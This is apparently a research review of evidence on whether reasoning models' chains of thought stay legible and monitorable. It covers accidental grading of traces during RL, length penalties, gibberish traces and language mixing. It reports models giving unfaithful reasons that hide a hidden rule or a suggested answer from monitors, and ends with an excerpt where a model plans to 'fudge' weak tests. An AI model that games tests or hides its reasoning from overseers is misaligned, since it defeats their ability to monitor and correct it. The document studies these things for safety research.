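For a while, Claude seemed to be a good test of the two views. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it stopped supervising traces directly during reinforcement learning, although it still fine-tuned the new models on traces from earlier models. The new models' reasoning stayed readable, which suggested that a model that starts with a clear style can keep it through reinforcement learning.

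Anthropic then disclosed that its reward system had sometimes received the traces after all. Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this happened in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second independent incident of its kind. Redwood Research adds in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were also affected.

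In these incidents, the grader that scored responses could read the trace as well as the answer. Even without instructions about the trace, a grader might score a response higher if its reasoning is clear and friendly. Training would then favour that style of reasoning, and the traces would no longer show what happens when a developer leaves them alone.

Schoen had argued for some time that Anthropic's training was clearly shaping its models' traces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at first disagreed, but Schoen quotes him as guessing that this kind of leak has affected all of Anthropic's models, and that later models also inherited the style of earlier ones. Schoen thinks people should now give less weight to the idea that Claude's traces are readable because it started with a good style. nostalgebraist doubts that showing some traces to a grader, with no instructions about them, would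 improve legibility more than fine-tuning on traces. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on traces, and by Schoen's own account o3's traces got worse. Schoen's explanation also doesn't easily account for Claude Mythos 5, whose traces became harder to read despite some accidental exposure.

Nobody knows how strongly the accidental grading affected Claude's language, or whether it made the traces clearer. So Claude's readable traces are now only weak evidence against Schoen's view, though they don't support it either.

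OpenAI also accidentally graded traces in some of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. It has a policy against grading traces because a model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of them. OpenAI discovered the mistake with a new automated check. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it.

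GPT-5.5 was not affected, so it might be a useful comparison, but it could have inherited its style from models that were. A cleaner test would train the same model twice from the same starting point and let the graders see the traces in only one of the runs. Schoen acknowledges that nobody has done such a controlled study for Claude, but thinks that insisting on one means going to unreasonable lengths to save the other explanation.

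## Does pressure to be brief make traces hard to read?

There is little evidence that pressure to be brief makes traces unreadable. When researchers have rewarded or requested short traces, they have mostly got plain English that contains less information, or clipped notes that make sense when read with the question. The clearest cases of gibberish came from other changes to training, such as making the model's choice of words more random.

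Rewarding only correct answers often makes traces longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew throughout its training, since extra tokens gave it more room to work and didn't reduce its reward. Longer traces are slower and more expensive for the developer to generate, and Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) say in *L1* that some models' traces run to tens of thousands of tokens. A developer who wants short traces therefore usually has to ask for them or reward them.

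### Two ways to reward a short trace

Aggarwal and Welleck put a token budget in the prompt, such as "Think for 500 tokens", and trained a small model with this reward:

reward = correctness − α × |budget − tokens used|

A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The model then loses α, set to 0.0003 points, for each token by which it misses the budget. If the budget is 500 tokens and the model uses 2,000, it misses by 1,500 and loses 0.45 points.

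The developers of the model Kimi k1.5 used no fixed budget. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula, which compares each response with the others to the same question:

length bonus = 0.5 − (tokens used − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The bonus runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response never gets a positive bonus, even if it is short. The developers multiply the bonus by a weight and add it to the score for correctness.

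| Response | L1 reward, budget 500 | Kimi length bonus, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1.00 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.45 | −0.5 |

The L1 reward penalizes using too few tokens as well as too many. A model that uses 500 tokens on a budget of 2,000 also loses 0.45, even if it needed only 500. Aggarwal and Welleck made a second version, L1-Max, in which a correct response scores more the further it stays under the budget and a wrong one scores nothing. The developers of HyperCLOVA X THINK used both versions, training the model for about 300 steps with the exact budget and then for about 100 with the maximum (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

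None of these rewards depends on how the trace is worded. A model can save tokens by dropping repeated checks, polite openings, grammar or steps that a reader needs. In principle, it could also invent a code.

### Three kinds of short trace

The invented note about the date test can shrink in at least three ways.

| Outcome | The note, shortened |
|---|---|
| Shorter and readable | "The function returns text, not a date. Convert it and rerun." |
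| Shorter, readable only with context | "date str, need obj. convert, rerun." |
| Shorter and unreadable | "d7 ∴ ok·q, rr" |

Even with the code open, a reader couldn't understand the last version without knowing what the model meant by "d7" and "q".

A trace can also be short and readable because it leaves the reasoning out, like "the answer is 5".

### What disappears first

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to limit each reasoning step to five words and showed them hand-written examples. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. A normal trace works through this in six numbered steps, while the draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8."

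The draft omits Jason, Denny, the lollipops and the definition of *x*. Anyone who has read the question can fill these in, so the draft belongs in the middle row of the table above.

In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to rate how important each token in existing traces was, and deleted the lowest-rated ones. They then fine-tuned a model on the shortened traces so that it would write that way itself. The method removed connecting words such as "so" and "since" early, along with "of", "the" and opening sentences that added little. Numbers and equations mostly stayed, and the number of steps didn't fall.

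Both groups tested their methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Style of trace | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full steps | 95.4% | 205 |
| GPT-4o | Five-word drafts | 91.1% | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full steps | 95.8% | 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five-word drafts | 91.4% | 40 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Full steps | 86.2% | 213 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TokenSkip, aiming to keep 70% | 82.5% | 150 |
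| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TokenSkip, aiming to keep 50% | 78.2% | 113 |

Most of the words in these traces were unnecessary. GPT-4o lost about four percentage points of accuracy when it used about a fifth of the tokens, whereas it scored only 53.3% with no working at all. With TokenSkip, Qwen2.5-14B went from 313 tokens to 181 and lost less than 0.4 points. But accuracy depends heavily on where the cuts are made. When Xia and colleagues stopped LLaMA halfway through its usual length, its accuracy fell to 7%.

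Models don't write good shorthand automatically. Without worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65.5% accuracy with short drafts, compared with 61.9% when answering directly and 90.4% when writing out full steps. Even with examples, small models lost more accuracy than large ones when they used drafts instead of full steps, with Qwen2.5-3B falling from 59.1% to 43.1%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen few such drafts in training.

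Xia and colleagues also checked whether a model could turn the shorthand back into sentences. One clipped trace contains "Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21", and LLaMA-3.1-8B expanded it into a clear explanation of how old Marcus is. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to read compressed traces. But the expansion also includes the equation M = D − 5, which is correct but was in neither the clipped trace nor the original. A model that expands shorthand is writing a plausible explanation, and it could fill a gap with a step the first model never took.

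The researchers in these two studies chose the style, so the results show which words a model can do without, but not which ones it would drop if it were rewarded for brevity and left to choose. The studies also used fairly easy problems and models that normally write a couple of hundred tokens, not reasoning models that write thousands.

Aggarwal and Welleck did leave the choice to the model. They counted typical reasoning words in its 512-token and 4,096-token outputs. Words for checking and correcting earlier steps were about twice as frequent in the long outputs, and words for drawing conclusions were two to ten times as frequent. So under a tight budget the model did less checking as well as wording its reasoning differently, and rewriting a short trace in full sentences wouldn't restore the missing checks.

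### What happened under very tight budgets

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026 through the AI safety research programme SPAR, is the most direct attempt to produce unreadable shorthand. The researchers hoped that a tight limit on reasoning length would push a model into compressed reasoning that worked but that people couldn't follow. They wanted to study an example of this, but the experiments didn't produce one.

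They used small models that DeepSeek had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's traces. For the budget experiments, they gave maths problems to the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and used a reward based on L1.

In the first experiment, some problems came with a budget of 10 tokens and others with 500. After 8,000 examples, the model used around 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% of them right. It got 88.8% of the 500-token problems right, and sometimes padded those responses by inventing and discussing a "second problem".

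They then set a budget of 50 tokens for every problem and trained for longer, on about 30,000 examples. By the end, the model had mostly stopped doing useful work and was adjusting its text to come out at exactly 50 tokens. One problem asks by how many metres A beats B in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. The model wrote that the speeds and the difference in times were known, and then "The result is 14 meters." The correct answer is 56 metres, because B takes 25 seconds, which is 8 metres a second, and has run 144 metres when A finishes.

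Every sentence in that trace is plain English. The trace is useless because it contains no calculation.

The reward itself probably explains much of this. As with DeepSeek's language reward, GRPO magnifies small differences between responses that are equally correct. Suppose a model gives five correct responses to a question, four of them 60 tokens long and one 50. With L1's α, their rewards differ by only 0.003, but the 50-token response gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. The same happens if all five are wrong. So on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, it is trained only to adjust its length.

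The SPAR researchers tried to soften the reward. Removing the penalty within a window around the budget helped somewhat on long runs. Phasing in the penalty slowed the learning but didn't change the result much. They also lowered the budget gradually over 30,000 problems. The model ended up averaging about 180 tokens, and its accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%.

These last traces were generally legible, though not always coherent. The model tended to write a plan in the trace, such as checking the sign of a function at several values, and leave the calculation for the visible answer.

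*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* presents the failure as some reassurance about token budgets, which it reports many leading models now train with. That reassurance is limited because the models were small, the tasks were all maths, and the runs were short. One of the programme's runs on GSM8K lasted 234 training steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

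Another reason to be careful about larger models is that they might more often get the right answer using a shorthand, and training can reinforce a shorthand only after that happens. A small model that is bad at drafts will rarely succeed this way, and will find it easier to leave the reasoning out. Claude Mythos 5 did end up with such a notation in the card puzzle, though not necessarily to save tokens.

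### What did produce gibberish

The SPAR researchers had much more success with temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At 1.5, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 100 times less likely, so unlikely tokens appear far more often.

They trained the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5 and added an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over many possible tokens. In several runs, the traces filled up with scraps of computer code and foreign scripts while accuracy held steady or rose. When they lowered the temperature to 1.3 or removed the bonus, they saw little or none of this.

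One trace works out how long Carrie needs to save for an $800 phone if she can trade in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The trace contains strings of Thai, Korean and programming terms, one of them in the middle of the word "babysitting". The text between these strings contains the complete, correct reasoning that she needs $560 and that this will take seven weeks.

Some of the same odd tokens came up in separate runs, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and the Chinese for "does not mean". It would be easy to take a recurring word like this for part of a code. But the researchers found no sign that the words did any work, and when they asked the model what the tokens meant, it couldn't explain them. (A model's account of its own writing is weak evidence either way.)

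The researchers trained the same model at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from a larger collection, then ran it at the ordinary temperature of 1. It still put nonsense into its traces, mostly in place of filler words, as in "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees", so the gibberish wasn't just a direct result of random sampling. This happened without an entropy bonus, and the researchers don't know why the bonus mattered in one setting and not the other.

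They also reversed the KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its earlier way of writing, so that it rewarded the model for moving away. The model often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks at the end, presumably because this was the easiest way to be different without spoiling the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, the traces of models under the same pressure often stayed fully legible.

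All these settings are unusual, and the researchers say so about the high temperatures in particular. But the results show that gibberish can spread without any pressure to be brief. Some of it, such as hundreds of appended punctuation marks, even makes the output longer.

A reader of the post described something similar from training a small Qwen model to forecast events. The model's traces got shorter on their own, apparently because the task was too hard for reasoning to help, so the reader added a penalty to keep them long. The traces looked normal with a target of 600 tokens, give or take 400. They turned strange at around 1,000 tokens and became "complete gobbledygook" at 1,600, which was about their original length.

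A second reader thought the model was producing harmless filler to use up the space. The first reader had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that developers should also watch what happens when a reward makes a trace longer than the model can use.

### Are efficient traces less useful to weaker models?

A person and a small model may get stuck in different places. Roytburg and colleagues ran their test on traces from 12 open models. They had two small, weaker models continue each trace from points throughout it and averaged the results. The problems were competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles that all 12 models had answered correctly.

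Models with longer traces tended to help the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which writes some of the longest traces, ranked first. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B ranked second, with traces averaging 5,716 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, had the highest accuracy of the 12 and fairly short traces with hardly any repetition, but ranked near the bottom.

This could mean that GPT-OSS-120B skips steps that only a strong reader can fill in. If so, its traces are readable only with context, in this case knowledge of the subject, and a mathematician might find them clear.

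Brevity can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-3-12B had the shortest traces, at 686 tokens, but ranked seventh of the 12 models. Magistral-Small's traces were also short, and it ranked last. The ranking stayed fairly similar when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length. Because the models differ in size, data and training, the comparison can't show what a length penalty would do to any one of them.

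The scores were related to how well a weak monitor could check the traces, at least in maths. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether a trace was right or wrong, and measured their performance with F1, which is high when a monitor catches most of the wrong traces and raises few false alarms. On the reasoning models' own mistakes, the average F1 was 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. It was 0.63 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, whose traces are about as concise as GPT-OSS-120B's, so again something besides length was involved. GPT-OSS-120B is the best of the models, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. When the researchers planted errors instead, its F1 was 0.83, much closer to the others.

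On science questions, traces that were more useful to weak models were no easier for the monitors to check. A small model that doesn't know the chemistry can't tell whether a claim is true, even if the trace explains it fully.

### What a length penalty did to monitoring

Lewis-Lim and colleagues varied the length reward and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition maths problems, using the L1 reward, the Kimi bonus and a hard cut-off called ThinkPrune. ThinkPrune stops each response at a fixed number of tokens, so it puts no pressure on responses already within that limit.

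They didn't measure readability. For faithfulness, they measured how much a trace helped other models predict what the model would answer on a similar question:

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations tested. With the L1 reward, Olmo3-7B's traces became about 70% shorter and the gain dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But with the Kimi bonus, Qwen3-8B's traces became 65% shorter and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Changes in the gain correlated only weakly with changes in length, and much more strongly with whether the model gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

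Before training with L1, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost no one else, and its traces gave glucose as the reason. After the training, on a medium budget, it also predicted diabetes for about half of prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The traces still gave glucose as the reason, but they had become a poor guide to the model's answers because those answers were now erratic. Longer traces wouldn't have fixed that.

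To test monitorability, the researchers added information to the question that might sway the answer, then checked whether another model could tell from the trace alone that it had. When the information was about the user's own views, the monitor's score fell by no more than 0.08 on a scale where 1 is best, even though some traces were 70% shorter. One short trace contains the statement "Greg is left leaning" and explains how this bears on the answer.

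The result was different for medical questions, where the researchers added a sentence naming a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believe it is correct. Most of the shortened traces lost 0.1 or less. But at the tightest L1 budget, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

How far a model's traces were from their usual length predicted this loss better than how short they were. At the 512-token budget, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore can't assume that one token count is safe for every model.

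The shortened traces hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B's traces often didn't mention the colleagues. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the added sentence in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues but treated them as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on its own, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect." That sentence is grammatical and easy to read, but a monitor could understand it and still miss why the model chose C.

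## Does the hard-to-read text contribute to the answer?

Some of the hard-to-read text probably contributes to the answer, but there is no good evidence that models use it as an efficient private code. Switching between Chinese and English seems to help one model with some maths problems. Jose did the main study of odder text, but much of what it found about DeepSeek-R1 now looks like the result of a badly configured server.

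If odd text were an efficient private code, removing it should make a model get more answers wrong, and the model's odd traces should do better than its plain ones on the same question. Jose tested both predictions, and only the first held.

### What Jose measured

Jose gave 14 models science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output. Another model, GPT-4o, graded how hard each trace was to read. These excerpts come from R1's attempts to count the possible products of a chemical reaction:

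| Illegibility score | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| 3 | "So unless dimerization occurs." |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "elimination of HBr sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" |
| 8 | "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

A chemist can still read the excerpt that scored 5, where "benz Sibelius" evidently stands for "benzyne". The one that scored 8 is hopeless.

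When the reasoning models other than Claude wrote illegibly, they usually started clearly, became less legible as they went on, and returned to clear text for the answer. Traces were less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model as R1 but almost never wrote this way, so Jose attributed the illegibility to reinforcement learning. In his paper's abstract, he links larger models to less legible traces when the training is similar, but in a later post he describes legibility as mostly unrelated to size.

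To find out whether QwQ needed the illegible text, Jose divided its traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and cut each trace where a chunk first scored 6 or more. When he gave QwQ the shortened traces and made it answer immediately, it gave 36% more wrong answers. The abstract instead reports a 53% fall in accuracy, which could describe the same result. If QwQ went from 40% right to 19% right, for example, its accuracy would fall by about 53% and its wrong answers rise by about 35%.

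To test the second prediction, Jose collected 100 responses from QwQ to each question and checked whether legibility correlated with correctness. Less legible responses were more often correct on some questions and less often on others. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Jose concluded that the illegible text was of some use to QwQ, but no more than ordinary language would have been. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because QwQ may write oddly mainly when an attempt is already going badly. If the odd text then helped some of those attempts succeed, that benefit could offset the bad starts and leave the correlation near zero.

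### The rerun with a different host

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. Targon was the host for the R1 results. nostalgebraist usually found R1's traces readable, but had noticed that badly configured servers could make it produce "token soup", a jumble of almost random-looking words. The jumble could appear in R1's final answers as well as its traces, which suggests a server fault more than a way of reasoning.

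In 2026, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test using Jose's code and a different host, Novita. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* gives the results, which cover 100 questions with three responses to each:

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
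| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Only three scored 5, and the problems GPT-4o identified in them were mild, such as repetition and confusing chemical notation.

DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so nobody can check either host against DeepSeek's own version. nostalgebraist argues that the host with the worse answers is more likely at fault. Rounding the model's numbers, which hosts often do to save memory, can't easily explain the difference, because both hosts apparently rounded R1 to the same precision.

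The gap in accuracy was widest on the questions where Targon's traces were least legible. Where those traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the gibberish had been an efficient code, R1 should have done worse on these questions without it, but it did better.

Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results. He said he should have tested which hosts were running the model properly. His score for R1 is therefore no longer good evidence about R1. His similar score for R1-Zero is also doubtful, although DeepSeek found that model's traces hard to read.

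The patterns within traces are also less certain. A server fault could make long traces deteriorate, because each stray word can lead to more. Such a fault might be more likely to affect traces for harder questions.

Jose thinks some findings may still hold, including the two tests of whether QwQ used its illegible text. He suspects that hosting matters less for Alibaba's models, but isn't confident. Someone would need to repeat those tests on a server known to work.

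The exchange also separated two meanings of "helping", since odd text might be better than no text but still worse than plain text. nostalgebraist's rerun supports the claim that R1's gibberish was worse than plain text. nostalgebraist suspects it was also no better than no text, but didn't test this.

### Graders that disagree

The graders are a problem even when the models are hosted correctly. lbernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026) describes how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a model to detect it. In a comment on Jose's post, lbernick adds that different graders gave inconsistent scores and may have been reacting to things other than illegibility, such as Chinese words that made sense in context. Other readers told Jose that his grader had given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was clear but hard to follow.

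A score that combines Chinese words, difficult chemistry and gibberish could hide real effects. If the Chinese words helped QwQ and the gibberish hurt it, the score's correlation with correct answers could be close to zero.

lbernick also tried a test that didn't involve cutting anything. QwQ received one complete trace, answered several times from it, and lbernick compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after lbernick controlled for length. So the longer traces may have been useful because they contained more work, whatever the wording was like.

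### Why cutting a trace short is a weak test

A commenter on Jose's post used an invented sum to explain the main problem with cutting a trace at its first odd word. A model is adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. It writes that 43 + 29 is 72, then "marinade marinade", then continues to 158 and 170 with more odd words among the numbers. If a researcher cuts the trace at the first "marinade", the model has to do the last two additions from 72 without writing them down. A wrong answer would show that the model needed to write the later sums, but it wouldn't show whether "marinade" had helped.

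Jose repeated his test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks keep the legible text just before the gibberish starts, but the model still loses every useful step after that point.

It would be fairer to delete only the nonsensical words. Jose agrees that useful words are often mixed in with them, but doubts that today's models can reliably tell them apart. When he asked a Claude model from before Claude 4 to explain one difficult passage, it only reported being confused. A newer model might do better.

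Cutting a trace short also forces the model to answer immediately from unfinished reasoning, which it never had to do in training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) gives an example of how much this can matter. Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained a model to approve or reject loans, rewarding it for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule while giving irrelevant reasons for its decisions.

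| What the model had to do | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Write its reasons, then decide | 99.5% |
| Decide immediately, though the prompt asked for reasons | 73.6% |
| Decide immediately, with a prompt that asked only for a decision | 81.3% |

The model wrote no reasons in either of the last two cases, so missing reasons can't explain the difference of almost eight percentage points between them. The mismatch between the prompt and what the model had to do probably explains it. Biddulph thinks unfamiliarity also explains the rest of the fall. That is plausible for such a simple rule, but the experiment can't rule out that writing the reasons helped.

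### Code, computation or leftovers

Odd text could be present in a successful trace for at least three reasons.

The hard-to-read text could be a code that carries intermediate results, as "72" does in the sum. Jose thinks this is unlikely, because QwQ's odd traces did no better than its plain ones and the Claude models he tested did well with readable reasoning.

The tokens could also be useful without meaning anything. Each one gives the model another pass through its layers, in which it can work on something it never writes down, much as saying "um" gives a person more time to work out a price. Jose suggests that some illegible tokens work this way.

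The text could also be a leftover that training kept because it appeared alongside correct answers, even though it does nothing for the finished model. Biddulph calls this vestigial reasoning, after organs that an animal has inherited but no longer uses. Jose uses the same term for tokens that give the model more computation, and Biddulph objects that something vestigial should be useless.

The loan model shows how leftovers can arise. In this example, the hidden rule is to approve only applicants with negative net income. Early in training, after mentioning income in a trace, the model will usually favour people with high incomes, which is wrong under this rule. Traces that ignore income, or discuss an applicant's degree instead, will lead to better results, so training makes them more common. By the end, the model may have learned the rule without writing it down, and its traces will still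 discuss degrees.

These leftover reasons are irrelevant but written in plain English. An explanation for them can show why training might fail to remove gibberish, but it can't by itself show why some text becomes gibberish.

One commenter on Biddulph's post guessed that a length penalty would remove most leftovers, since every useless token would lower the reward. Biddulph agreed, but worried that the same penalty would encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into the remaining tokens. If the commenter is right, odd text that remains under a strong length penalty is less likely to be a leftover.

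The explanation could also change during training. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, small models wrote gibberish that seemed not to contribute to their answers. A commenter on the paper expects that longer training would teach models to make some use of the gibberish because it is already there. If so, studies of different models, or of the same model at different stages of training, might get results that seem to contradict each other.

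### A test with retraining

Biddulph proposed a better test in the comments on Jose's post. A researcher would collect a model's traces and answers, delete the illegible tokens from the traces, and fine-tune the model on the edited traces with the original answers. Traces without illegible tokens would then resemble ones the model was trained on. A second version would replace the illegible tokens with dots, which would keep the extra passes through the model's layers but remove any meaning the tokens carried.

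The three explanations predict different results:

| If the odd text is | After deleting it and retraining | After replacing it with dots and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Extra computation | Accuracy falls | Accuracy recovers |
| A leftover | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers |

One commenter was 90% confident that deleting the illegible text and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3% for any of Jose's models. Jose expected a bigger loss for models whose traces are at least as illegible as o3's. He had wanted to run a similar experiment but never did.

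The test has two weaknesses. If the editor deletes useful words by mistake, the odd text would look more important than it is. Retraining could also teach the model a new way to solve the problems. If accuracy recovered, that would show the model can manage without the odd text, but it might still have used that text before retraining.

### Models trained on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The models had half a billion parameters and learned only to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

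The correct traces were records of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest estimated total path length:

estimated total = steps taken so far + horizontal distance to the goal + vertical distance to the goal

For example, if a cell is 5 steps from the start and the goal is 3 columns and 4 rows away, the estimate is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The trace records each cell's position, the steps so far and the remaining distance. Every entry follows fixed rules, so a program can check whether a trace is valid, which nobody can do for a long trace in ordinary English.

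Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with a record of a search through a different one. Models trained on swapped traces found correct paths about as often as models trained on correct traces, and did better on kinds of maze that weren't in the training data. Correct traces had given a large improvement over training on solutions alone, so the benefit can't have depended entirely on what the traces meant.

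*Position* (2025), by the same group, adds that accuracy was high when the training traces were all correct or all swapped, and dipped only when the two were mixed. The group suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than a meaningful one.

Even the models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Reinforcement learning then made the paths more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid, and in some cases validity fell. Trace length also had little relation to how much searching a maze required.

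These results make it more believable that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They are also evidence against the idea that the text is a code, at least for the swapped traces before reinforcement learning. Each maze was paired with an unrelated trace, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to encode anything about the maze in what it wrote.

These models differ greatly from QwQ or o3, though. The researchers trained them only on mazes and chose the traces used in training. A large model that multiplies long numbers may depend on its written intermediate results in a way that a small maze-solver doesn't.

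### Does mixing languages help?

Language mixing is easier to test than gibberish, because software can tell Chinese characters from English words without a grader. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to 500 maths problems in Chinese, but in only 0.6% of its responses to the same problems in English.

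They then blocked English words, so the model could choose only from the remaining tokens at each step. Its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems out of 500. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0017).

On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, blocking English instead made the model more accurate. Li and colleagues think the model was better at these questions in Chinese but habitually switched to English.

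Blocking words has some of the same drawbacks as cutting a trace short, since the model may have been about to write one of the blocked words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may lower accuracy. But the exam results improved, so it can't always lower accuracy by much.

They also tested individual switches by comparing a complete response that contained the switch with one that didn't. They tested 2,670 switches on the exam questions, including some they had forced on the model. About 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, about 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% did the reverse. Any small change in wording can change the course of a long trace, so some of these effects may have had nothing to do with language. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would have been a useful comparison.

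Li and colleagues next trained a small separate network to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether a switch would help. They used its predictions to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on the maths problems and 2.92 on the exam questions. Each exam test used only about 24 questions, so the second gain is less than one extra correct answer per test.

Li and colleagues call language mixing a deliberate strategy, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Their evidence from training is also inconsistent. Early in the reinforcement learning of another, smaller model, responses that mixed languages scored 0.438 on average, compared with 0.281 for single-language responses. By step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.555, although few of them remained.

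Some language switches have an obvious use. In the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined". That word takes one token, while the usual Chinese terms take two. It is also more precise, because one of the Chinese terms can mean "meaningless" and the other can mean "not yet defined". A bilingual mathematician might make the same choice and would have no trouble reading it.

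## Where does the comparison with inner speech hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for clipped traces. A model that writes "Hard" and a person who thinks it can both leave out what is hard, because each already has the context. The comparison fails for much of o3's odd vocabulary, where the problem is the words used and no words are missing. People and models probably arrive at similar short forms in different ways.

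### A clipped line with its missing words restored

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows excerpts from the training of a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. In one, the model has to write complex mathematical functions that pass a set of tests. It identifies that the tests check very little and writes, "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard."

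| As written | With the missing words | Words left out |
|---|---|---|
| "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely?" | "So do we need to implement the analyze polynomial function completely?" | do, to, the, function |
| "Many details." | "There are many details." | there, are |
| "Hard." | "It would be hard." | it, would, be |

The full version has 19 words and the original has 10. Apart from "function", all the missing words are grammatical.

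"Hard" is a good example of predicativity because it keeps the comment about the job and drops the job itself. "Many details" works the same way. The first sentence fits less well because it keeps "we", which someone talking to themselves hardly needs, and drops "to" and "the", as people used to do in telegrams. Vygotsky distinguished predicativity from telegram style. The analyze functions were already the topic, so a fully predicative version would be "Completely? Many details. Hard."

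The rest of the excerpt is also less predicative than "Hard." Only about four of its 22 sentences leave out the subject, and most keep it, as in "They don't inspect details."

The missing subject leaves some doubt about the meaning. OpenAI takes the line to mean that a genuine solution would "presumably" be hard, but the model might have meant only the polynomial function. The doubt doesn't matter much here, because the next sentence begins "But we could fudge".

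### A drifted phrase with nothing to restore

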